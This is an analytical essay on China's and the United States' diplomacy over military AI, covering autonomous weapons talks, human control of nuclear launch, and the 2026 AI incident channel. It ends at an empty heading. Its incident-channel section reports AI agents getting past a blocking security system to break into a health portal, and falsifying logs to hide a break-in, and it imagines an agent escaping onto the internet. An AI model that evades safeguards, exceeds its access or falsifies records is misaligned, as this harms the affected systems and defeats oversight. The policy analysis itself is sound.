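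The supporters of a treaty gave up most of their demands in the last hours. Løvold (2026) describes the overnight changes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Under the draft at about 2 a.m., members would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both terms. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts agree on the outcome.

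Members now have two years to develop an instrument and have not decided whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity.

China's role in this is unclear. Løvold blamed Russia and the United States and did not mention China. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) named the United States, Israel and Russia among the opponents of binding rules. China must at least have tolerated the final text, since any member could have blocked it. We can't tell whether it would also have tolerated the stronger draft, because Russia rejected that draft before China had to decide.

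China was much more open to criticism in 1996 because it was the last country still testing nuclear weapons. This time Russia and the United States took the blame, so China could avoid committing itself without drawing criticism.

### Three summits and three declarations

The REAIM summits cover much more than autonomous weapons, including the decision support systems that the PLA wants for its commanders. Each summit produced a non-binding declaration that governments could endorse. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compares how much support the declarations received.

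| Summit | Declaration | Countries that endorsed it | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes, according to RSIS | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 | No | No |

News reports disagree on whether China endorsed the 2023 declaration. RSIS, a research institute, states that it did, but its account is weaker evidence than the host government's official list, so China's endorsement is likely but not certain. If RSIS is right, China joined at the start and then withdrew its support. Otherwise, it has never endorsed any of the three declarations.

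The Seoul commitment on nuclear weapons probably doesn't explain China's refusal there. Delegates promised to keep nuclear weapons solely under human control, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024), but two months later Xi accepted much the same principle in an agreement with President Biden. China also refused to endorse the A Coruña declaration, which doesn't mention human control of nuclear launch.

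The A Coruña text's twenty points included human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training for the people who use military AI, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Governments also affirmed that international law applies to military AI and that armies should test it throughout its life. They left out two recommendations from an expert commission set up by the first summit: a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear launch and a permanent forum for dialogue.

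A careful army would do most of the rest for its own benefit. PLA Daily has called for better tests and for commanders to keep the final say. At the summit, China declined to endorse these principles, even though Li Chijiang, the foreign ministry official who led its delegation, called on all countries to obey humanitarian law and keep their weapons under human control.

The ministry's account of the summit emphasized the role of the United Nations and the need for "broad consensus", according to the English version in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, a newspaper run by the city's party committee, was more explicit about why China didn't sign. He wrote that "responsible use" was too vague and that the declaration did nothing to balance the advantages of countries that had developed military AI first.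 He thought the declaration could lock in Western dominance, and added that China was catching up quickly and needed room to develop and deploy its own military AI.

That last reason is probably about as close as a Chinese newspaper will come to saying that China refused restraint to preserve its chance of gaining an advantage. But Jin is a journalist and may have been guessing at the government's motives. Two of his reasons are also hard to reconcile, since he thought the declaration might restrict China's freedom but also that it had too little binding force to be worth signing. Both can be true only if Chinese officials feared that a voluntary declaration would later become the basis for binding rules.

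Jin raised a third problem, verification. Each country may prefer that everyone obey the rules, but it also fears that a rival will secretly break them and gain an advantage. He thought this fear discouraged both China and the United States from signing. If Chinese officials agree, they might prefer a declaration with inspections to one without, although they would then have to let foreigners examine military software. Jin did not say whether China would accept that.

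The American refusal made China's less politically damaging. In 2024 China turned down a text that its main rival had endorsed. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* lists Israel, Russia and the United States among the other countries that refused in 2026. The middle powers that did sign can hardly counterbalance the militaries that stayed out. Michael Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, warned after the summit that multilateral talks on autonomous weapons might become disconnected from what armies were doing.

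### What China's promises would require of the PLA

China has made many of its own statements about military AI since 2021, when it submitted a position paper to the CCW. Li Song, its arms control envoy, presented the paper and said China opposed any use of AI to gain "absolute military superiority" or to threaten another country's sovereignty or territory, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*.

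This would barely restrict the PLA. The PLA can seek to detect American submarines better than the Americans detect Chinese ones without seeking *absolute* superiority, which few governments admit to wanting. The war it mainly prepares for is an invasion of Taiwan, which Beijing would not consider an attack on another country's sovereignty because it regards the island as part of China.

The Chinese delegation at A Coruña committed China, in a single sentence, to advancing "military intelligentization" and to refraining from an AI arms race. Chinese officials see no contradiction, because they describe their programme as a response to national security needs. Any country can describe its programme that way, so the promise doesn't rule out any particular purchase.

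The promise to keep weapons under human control is more meaningful, because the PLA could clearly break it. An inspector could cut the radio link to a drone during an exercise and watch whether it went on to attack. A drone that attacked would fail China's 2022 requirement that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. But no inspector has the right to run such a test, and China has not proposed giving anyone that right.

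China also promised "policy transparency" at A Coruña. As a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, it must already review whether its new weapons are legal. Mako notes that China, much like other major powers, reveals almost nothing about these reviews. Publishing even a summary of how it reviewed one autonomous drone would require the PLA to give up some secrecy, and would be better evidence of restraint than another statement of principle.

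None of these texts contains an order to the armed forces. In its 2022 paper, China wrote about what "countries" should do or could consider, and never mentioned the PLA. Diplomatic papers are usually written this way. The CMC may have issued stricter rules in private, but a foreign government can't rely on rules it has never seen.

### Costless rules or the wrong forum?

China's record so far fits the view that it backs rules on military AI only when they don't require it to give anything up. It proposed a ban on using, but not developing, weapons that armies would have no good reason to buy. It supports a treaty once conditions are mature, but it abstained when most countries said the time for one had come.

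China may object to who writes the rules and how, rather than to restraint itself. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, and other governments could only decide whether to endorse the result. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which meets in Geneva, works by consensus, so China has a veto there. In a working paper, China (2025) called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for autonomous weapons and asked members to build consensus.

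In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5, with five abstentions, for a resolution on military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States and Russia opposed it. According to Bruun and colleagues, China was not among the countries that voted against or abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. China was apparently willing to accept, or at least not resist, a text from the sponsors of REAIM when they brought it to the United Nations. But the resolution only arranged three days of informal discussions, so China gave up nothing by accepting it.

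China's preference for the CCW can't explain why it abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in the same month, because that resolution sent the work back to the CCW and asked only for progress towards future negotiations. Nor can it explain why China's own proposal is so narrow. China wrote the 2022 paper for the CCW and could have proposed to ban any weapon that nobody can stop after launch, but it limited the ban to weapons that also have four other features.

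A dispute over drafting better explains some of this. A treaty with a loose definition might cover air-defence systems that armies have used for decades, so a government could want precise terms before it agreed to negotiate. But countries normally settle definitions during negotiations. China's objection to vague wording is also less convincing because its own papers use words such as "prudent" and "responsible".

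These cases show less about whether China would accept a reciprocal limit, because nobody asked it to give up a useful weapon in exchange for an American promise to do the same. The declarations in Seoul and A Coruña would have limited neither country much. The United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons throughout 2026, so a Chinese leader willing to trade limits would have had no partner.

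The next two years of talks in Geneva could provide a better test, because a small change to China's proposal would make it a real limit. If members banned every lethal weapon that selects its own targets and that nobody can stop after launch, the PLA and the US military would both have to give up the munition without a radio. China's diplomats would then have to either oppose a ban based on two features from their own list or accept that the PLA must give up a weapon it might want.

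## The 2024 agreement on nuclear launch decisions

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met during an Asia-Pacific economic summit in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That single sentence was the closest China and the United States came to an agreement on military AI before 2026. Two months earlier, China had turned down the Seoul declaration, which contained a similar clause.

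Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). China seems to have been the reluctant side. In September GZERO Media had reported, citing the White House, that China refused to make such a commitment, and its *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) mentioned "months of reported resistance" before the meeting. Chinese officials may have seen a military disadvantage in the promise. They may also have been saving a concession that gave up little for a summit, where it would earn more goodwill.

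### What each government published

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) has a three-sentence paragraph on AI. The Chinese government's account, from the state news agency Xinhua, covers the same material in one sentence near the end.

| Subject | White House | Xinhua, translated from Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier talks | "candid and constructive dialogue on AI" | Candid and constructive dialogue on AI *governance* |
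| Risk | "address the risks of AI systems" | Nothing |
| Safety | "improve AI safety" | Nothing |
| Cooperation | Improve international cooperation | Strengthen international cooperation |
| Benefits | "promote AI for good for all" | Much the same |
| Nuclear weapons | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Much the same |
| Other military AI | Consider the risks and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing |

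The nuclear clause is the only commitment about weapons that appears in both accounts. Sullivan told reporters that it would be in the readout, so officials had presumably negotiated the wording. The Chinese sentence is slightly ambiguous. It can mean that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, or that the two countries should stand by a decision to have humans control the use of those weapons. Xinhua's English report *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) resolves the ambiguity with the phrase "human control, instead of AI".

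The omission of the last row matters most for the PLA. A promise to develop military AI prudently, if China took it seriously, would apply to the targeting and command software that PLA units are trying to buy. The wording can't have been the obstacle, because China's own papers on autonomous weapons also call for prudence and responsibility. Beijing may have thought the sentence too bland to print, or it may not have wanted to promise Washington any restraint outside nuclear weapons. An American negotiator can quote China's own news agency to hold Xi to the nuclear clause, but not to the sentence on other military AI.

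Xinhua gave much more space to Xi's complaints. Xi told Biden that neither country may deny the other its legitimate right to development in order to stay ahead, and he listed that right among China's four "red lines". He was probably thinking of American export controls, but a Chinese official could use the same argument against any limit on AI that preserved an American lead.

### One step in a longer chain

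A leader who decides whether to use nuclear weapons depends on many people and machines. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* describes nuclear command, control and communications as a set of connected systems for watching the enemy, planning, deciding, managing the forces and carrying out orders. Suppose a Chinese satellite detects a flash of heat over the Pacific that might be an American missile. An alarm would pass through roughly these steps:

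| Step | What happens | What AI could do | Does the Lima sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites and radars pick up heat or movement | Separate a rocket from sunlight, weather and clutter | No |
| Warning | Officers judge whether the signal is an attack and raise the alarm | Combine the data and raise the alarm by itself | No |
| Assessment | Staff estimate who fired, how many missiles and at what, and list possible responses | Make the estimates and recommend a response | No |
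| Decision | The leader orders a nuclear strike or holds back | Give the order in the leader's place | Yes |
| Launch | Crews check the order, prepare the missiles and fire | Route the order around broken links, assign targets, fire the missiles | Only if the software could fire without a human decision |

China and the United States could each use software to replace the officers who assess warnings of an attack and still keep the promise they made in Lima. Stanislav Petrov was one such officer in the best-known false alarm, in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. The promise would not cover his job, because he had no authority to launch anything.

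Mennesson and Harjani explain in their RSIS analysis why such software might fail. Developers have little data to train and test it on because nuclear command systems are so sensitive, so software that does well in simulations could misread a real event. An enemy might also corrupt the training data to make the system ignore certain threats, possibly without anyone noticing until a crisis. People under pressure tend to trust a machine's recommendation because it looks objective. If the software reported an attack with 97% confidence and Xi had six minutes to respond, he would still make the decision himself but would have little basis for disagreeing.

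Other governments have used wider wording. France and Britain have a policy of keeping humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear weapons. "Informing" would cover the warning and the assessment. The Seoul declaration called for humans to control and be involved in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China may have found the narrower Lima sentence easier to accept, though the nuclear clause was probably not its main objection in Seoul.

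Some of the Chinese specialists in Bresnick's study worried about false alarms, which arise at steps the Lima sentence does not cover. The specialists gave reasons for a wider limit than the one Xi accepted, but they did not reveal how much AI China's nuclear forces already use. Nuclear powers rarely disclose anything about these systems.

### Why automated launch is worth little to China

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. If it keeps that promise and waits until an attack has landed, it does not need to fire within minutes, as long as enough missiles survive, along with people who can give the order. For decades China also stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, under the CMC's control. Even if a computer had made the decision to retaliate in one second, soldiers would still have had to bring out the warheads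 and mount them.

Party control is another reason to keep the launch decision away from machines. Xi won't let his generals decide on nuclear war, and he has recently expelled several of them for disloyalty. A program that could launch nuclear weapons by itself would give some of that power to the engineers who wrote it and to any hacker who broke into it. Xi would have good reason to refuse such a program even if he never considered AI safety.

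The one real use of automatic retaliation would be to respond if an enemy killed the leaders before they could. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, known in the West as "Dead Hand", to pass on launch orders in that case, although it is usually described as still involving a few officers. The danger may be greater for China now than when Xi met Biden, because the CMC is down to two members. If an attack killed both, it might be unclear who could order a response. A machine would solve this problem without requiring Xi to trust a general with launch authority in advance. But a fault in the machine could start the war it was supposed to deter, so the advantage he gave up in Lima was small, though probably not zero.

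### How launch on warning would raise the cost

A country with a launch-on-warning posture plans to fire its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. China has a stronger reason to adopt this posture now that its nuclear build-up includes hundreds of silos, which can't move and so can be targeted once an enemy finds them on satellite images. The Pentagon's annual reports on the PLA describe China as working towards such a posture, and translate the Chinese term for it as "early warning counterstrike".

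Chinese officials can reconcile this with no first use as long as the warning is correct, since the enemy would have fired first. If the warning is false, China would start a nuclear war while believing it was retaliating.

This posture leaves little time to decide. Suppose a missile from an American submarine would take fifteen minutes to arrive. If China needed five minutes to detect and confirm the attack and another five to send the order and launch, Xi would have five minutes to decide. Software that cut the first stage to one minute would give him nine. AI used this way would give a human more control over the decision. It would give a human less control if commanders used the saved minutes to shorten the whole process, or if the software was faster because it skipped checks that an officer would have made.

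Automated launch would also become more useful. If nobody could reach Xi within five minutes, the missiles in the silos might be destroyed, whereas a machine with authority to fire would launch them in time. China gave up little by making the promise in 2024, but it could therefore have to give up much more to keep it. Keeping the promise under those conditions would be much better evidence of restraint than making it was.

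### A wider text at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on a much wider rule, which Mexico had proposed. In the resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states took note of what Biden and Xi had affirmed and urged other countries to make similar declarations. They also demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. That would cover every step from the satellite to the missile. They urged the nuclear powers to publish policies that put this into practice. The resolution isn't legally binding.

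The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. China abstained, as RSIS reports, even though the resolution cited China's own promise with approval.

France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out the ways AI could improve nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. China explained its vote in the disarmament committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers.

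Some countries without nuclear weapons also had doubts, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between AI's risks and benefits. Switzerland voted in favour but thought a paragraph on malfunctions and hacking did not distinguish the faults of AI from those of any digital system. Egypt complained that Mexico had already given up much of its ambition in order to win over the nuclear powers, which still "elected to turn their back".

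Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, a disarmament campaign's report on the session, saw "grave danger" in the nuclear powers' refusal to support the resolution. The votes are weaker evidence of danger than that suggests, because a government can oppose the text without wanting machines to launch missiles. Britain and France voted against it even though their own policy already goes further than the Lima sentence. China's abstention does show that it was unwilling to endorse human control over the whole chain on these terms, but it had little reason to go further while the United States was voting no.

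The principle has gained support since then. On 19 October 2026, India told the same committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In early December, the Indian news site ETV Bharat reported that 75 countries at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons had called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons entirely under human control. China and the other eight nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference.

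Neither account of the Lima meeting mentions any way to check the promise. Inspectors would have to examine some of the most secret computers in both countries, and engineers could change the software after the inspection. Even if inspectors saw an officer give the order during an exercise, they couldn't tell whether the same system had a mode that worked without an officer.

### A cheap promise and a possible second step

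Xi gave up very little when he made the promise, and the United States accepted the same limit. His nuclear policy made AI control of launches almost useless, and his distrust of subordinates made it unattractive. Fear of an accidental war may well have influenced him, since both countries would share that risk, but the party's wish to keep the decision for itself also explains his choice.

Sullivan called the agreement an important first step towards dealing with a long-term strategic risk, in an NPR report carried by WUTC (2024), an American radio station. He also thought it showed that the two rivals could "manage risk in vital areas", according to the transcript published by the American Presidency Project. He has a point, because once both leaders have agreed that one military decision is too dangerous to give to software, their officials can ask which others are. China also accepted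 the commitment within a few months of refusing it.

The 2025 UN vote gives little support to that hope. A year after Lima, China abstained on a wider rule and the United States voted against it. Nuclear diplomacy in general has also gone badly. The May 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The evidence from the United Nations favors the view that the 2024 agreement required no real sacrifice.

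A second step that required some sacrifice would have to cover early warning. For example, China and the United States could each promise that no alarm would reach the leader until an officer had examined data from two different kinds of sensor. That might take several minutes, which China could easily spare if it planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, but not if it planned to launch on warning. Beijing would therefore find such a promise easier to make now than after putting more of its missiles on alert.

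## The 2026 talks between Xi and Trump

Xi and President Trump met three times in 2026 but made no promise about early warning. According to the American side, they did reach an understanding that was broader than the Lima sentence and covered all "major military actions". The two governments published little about it, so most of the evidence is each side's account of the meetings.

At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Xi and Trump agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Both countries worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Officials had held one such dialogue before, in Geneva in May 2024.

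### Washington in September

Economic officials prepared the September summit. The two sides discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents.

On 24 September, before he received Xi at the White House, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Xi then said in his public remarks that the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*.

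Trump may have described China's position correctly, even though these statements seem to conflict. Xi didn't name any limit he wanted, and a leader can want people to stay in control of AI and still oppose new rules for it. An American official had a different impression, telling the newspaper that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. Trump was not offering a mutual limit, so Xi had none to accept or refuse.

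Xi accepted that the two countries would compete, but wanted "a race of catching up with one another" rather than a fight that one side must lose. He also called for regular talks between the two militaries and better ways to communicate in a crisis. Such talks could prevent a war, but they would not require the PLA to give up any weapon.

The two governments' accounts of the results nearly match. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same dialogue and channel, with a round of the dialogue in November. Neither government announced any limit on what the other could build.

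The two governments differed over what to call AI. The White House said that both countries had agreed to use "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), and Chinese officials kept using "artificial intelligence". The disagreement itself is trivial, but it shows that the White House may report an agreement that Beijing has not confirmed.

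China did make a diplomatic concession by accepting a narrower format than it wanted, though the PLA gave up nothing. China had long argued for broad rules on AI negotiated through the United Nations, while the United States preferred narrow arrangements for safety warnings. When a foreign reporter asked on 28 September whether the new mechanism was closer to the American approach, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, didn't answer directly. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said China was also willing to talk to Washington, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*.

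### The round due in November

It is unclear whether officials held a separate round of the dialogue in November. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" it. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's Chinese account of that meeting doesn't mention a delegation, a round of the AI dialogue or a date for one. The two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised, or officials may have met without publicity.

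The attendance lists for the leaders' meeting are clearer. Xi brought eight officials, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, including his close aide Cai Qi, Vice Premier He Lifeng, Foreign Minister Wang Yi, the finance minister and the head of the economic planning agency. None came from the PLA, and Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the CMC, was not listed. Trump's party included Bessent, the secretaries of state and commerce and the trade representative, but no defence official. Such lists can be incomplete.

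Xi chairs the CMC, so he could make a promise on the PLA's behalf without a general present. But he would need officers to work out what the promise meant for a particular drone or command system. China's delegation to the test-ban talks of the 1990s included a PLA officer. If no officer takes part in the AI dialogue, the two countries will struggle to agree on anything detailed enough to restrict a weapon.

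### What Bessent said and what Beijing published

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. He called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, pointed out that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

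Xinhua devoted one sentence to AI risk, in which Xi said that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI *anquan* risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He did not mention weapons or armed forces, and Xinhua presented the sentence as his view, not as something the two leaders had agreed on. Xinhua did report that they agreed on a plan of action for a "constructive" and stable relationship, which could one day include limits on military AI.

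The ambiguity of *anquan* appeared again in the translations. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi warns of "safety risks", whereas the Xinhua wording quoted by Rediff (2026), an Indian news site, is "security risks". The reference to human control makes safety the more natural reading, but neither translation mentions the military.

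Trump's remarks don't make clear what the leaders agreed, and none of those cited here mentions weapons. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that he told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimum limits on AI would be good. When the interviewer asked what the limits were, he replied that the two had not discussed definitions. On 20 November he announced "joint guardrails", which Russia's state news agency, Sputnik, reported as common safety rules. He had also told the summit that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI.

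No Chinese official has publicly confirmed or denied Bessent's account. This silence doesn't confirm it, since there are at least three possible explanations. Xi may have said only what Xinhua printed, and Bessent may have applied a general remark to the military. Xi may have agreed in private but not wanted to bind the PLA in public. In 2024, Xinhua likewise left out the White House's sentence about developing military AI responsibly. Or Beijing may have thought the American version inaccurate but not worth correcting, since a denial would have embarrassed Trump shortly before the next summit.

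Trump also said after Shenzhen that Xi agreed with him about limiting nuclear weapons, and Xinhua's account contains nothing about that either. The Lima promise is better documented because both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more of what the PLA does, but China could deny having made it.

### A swarm that picks its own targets

Even if Xi agreed to exactly what Bessent described, it's hard to tell what that was. During the interview, Bessent gave three versions of the understanding that would have very different effects.

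Suppose a PLA officer launches a hundred armed drones towards a group of warships near Taiwan. After the launch, software in the drones finds the ships, classifies each as hostile or not, and attacks the hostile ones without anyone approving the individual targets.

| Bessent's words | What they would cover | Would the swarm be allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes | Every decision, including the choice of each ship | Probably not, unless launching the drones counts as being involved in what they do later |
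| AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Only actions that count as major | Only if the attack isn't major, or if the officer's order means the swarm isn't autonomous |
| No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Only the start of a major operation | Yes, because an officer launched it |

Bessent is a finance official and was speaking in a television interview, so he may not have noticed the differences. But there is no official text to check his remarks against. In late November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

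The word "major" could refer to the number of weapons, the number of people they might kill or the political consequences. The choice matters because a small attack can start a large war. One drone that autonomously sank an American destroyer would be a small operation, but much more dangerous than a hundred unarmed drones photographing a coastline. A definition meant to prevent accidental war would therefore have to take into account the target as well as the size of the force.

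"Involved" is just as vague. The officer could approve each target, watch the attack with the power to stop it, or launch the drones and leave them unsupervised. China's 2022 paper on autonomous weapons requires that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, which is stricter than the last option. On the loosest reading, then, Xi agreed to less in Shenzhen than his diplomats had already proposed in Geneva.

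A person can also take part in a decision without understanding what the software has done. CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television programme, retold a CNN report about an American patrol that prepared to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying nuclear material. An officer checked the report at the last moment and discovered that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. People were involved throughout, but they avoided a confrontation because one of them checked where the information came from.

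Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders in wartime could come to rely on such software unless clear rules reserved certain decisions for people. He also said nobody had yet worked out concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that the two countries should do this "homework" before a catastrophe.

### "Nothing to do with competition"

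CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could work with China to limit military AI while also trying to win the AI race. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an article for The Epoch Times, he replied that these were "two very different" matters. He said that the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead, but that agreeing that a human must be involved in launching a major military operation had "nothing to do with competition."

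If he is right, neither country gives up an advantage under the understanding. That fits the loosest of the three wordings, since Xi presumably doesn't want a machine to start a major operation any more than he wants one to launch nuclear weapons.

The strictest wording would require a person to approve every target, which would greatly affect competition by taking away some of the speed the PLA wants from AI. If one officer needed ten seconds to approve each of the hundred drones' targets, approving them all would take nearly 17 minutes, and many of the ships might have moved or fired back by then. Ten officers could do it in under two minutes, but every drone would still need a working radio link. If the Americans obeyed the same rule, both sides would give up useful speed.

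Bessent may have meant only that rivals can agree on a common danger while they compete over everything else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. He also had a political reason to make the agreement sound as if it required little of the United States, because Trump had just told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Still, the American government behaved as though it had given up nothing. Seven weeks earlier, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Bessent didn't suggest that the understanding would change those plans, and a Chinese planner who read about them would have little reason to cancel his own drone swarm.

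### An incident channel without shared thresholds

The incident channel is the most practical result of the 2026 talks. American officials and journalists compare it to the Cold War "red telephone", an encrypted telegraph line that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1963 after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous.

Suppose an American company's AI agent, meant to test the security of one network, escapes onto the internet and shuts down a Chinese port. Beijing might take this for the start of a war. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, warns that as AI becomes more autonomous, it will be harder to tell a malfunction from an attack. A quick message from Washington, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might persuade Beijing not to retaliate.

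This is plausible. In June, an OpenAI agent that was collecting medical data broke into an Australian government health portal after a security system blocked it. In another case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

The two governments have not said which incidents they must report. In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither the kind of incident nor the form of notice was clear. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, had told CCTV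 that he understood the channel was already running. But on the day of the meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details were still to come, so the channel may have opened before the governments agreed on how to use it.

Without a threshold, either government can send a warning when it wants to, and that alone could be valuable in a crisis. But the other side can learn almost nothing from silence. If both countries had promised to report every agent that entered a foreign network without permission, and China then found an unknown agent in a power station, the lack of an American message would suggest that the Americans either didn't know about it or had sent it on purpose. A government could also use the channel to call a deliberate cyberattack an accident.

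Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments could then agree on a threshold and give the job to technical staff. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

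Reporting an incident would be a modest sacrifice, because a country that explained how its agent got into a foreign network would reveal something about what its models can do and how its safeguards failed. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect such information. The PLA would be especially reluctant to explain a failure in a secret system, and the two governments have not said whether the channel covers military AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested discussing AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. China could cooperate on all of these topics without slowing any of its weapons programmes.

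### What the unofficial talks achieved

Chinese and American scholars have worked on the missing definitions for years. Xiao's centre at Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Diplomats call such meetings "track two" because the participants don't represent their governments and can discuss ideas that officials can't yet endorse.

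The two institutions have each published research reports, including three on AI terminology. If officials want to write down what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen, they will need Chinese and English terms for "autonomous" and "human control" that mean the same thing. In seven years, the institutions' talks have not produced a limit on any weapon, and it's hard to say how much they contributed to the official agreements.

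The Chinese participants are cautious about going further. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, advises the two governments to deepen their agreed principles on military AI instead of rushing into detailed military talks. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and that both sides should also consider its benefits there. He proposes that experts break nuclear decisions into steps, identify the risks at each step and look for red lines that both sides could accept.

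Sun also suggests extending human control from nuclear weapons to other "strategic systems with high deterrence potential", starting with unofficial talks about which systems qualify. This promise would be better defined than the one Bessent described. It could also require a real sacrifice from the PLA if the list included weapons it would otherwise make autonomous. But Sun is a scholar, and neither government has adopted the proposal.

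### What each side expects next

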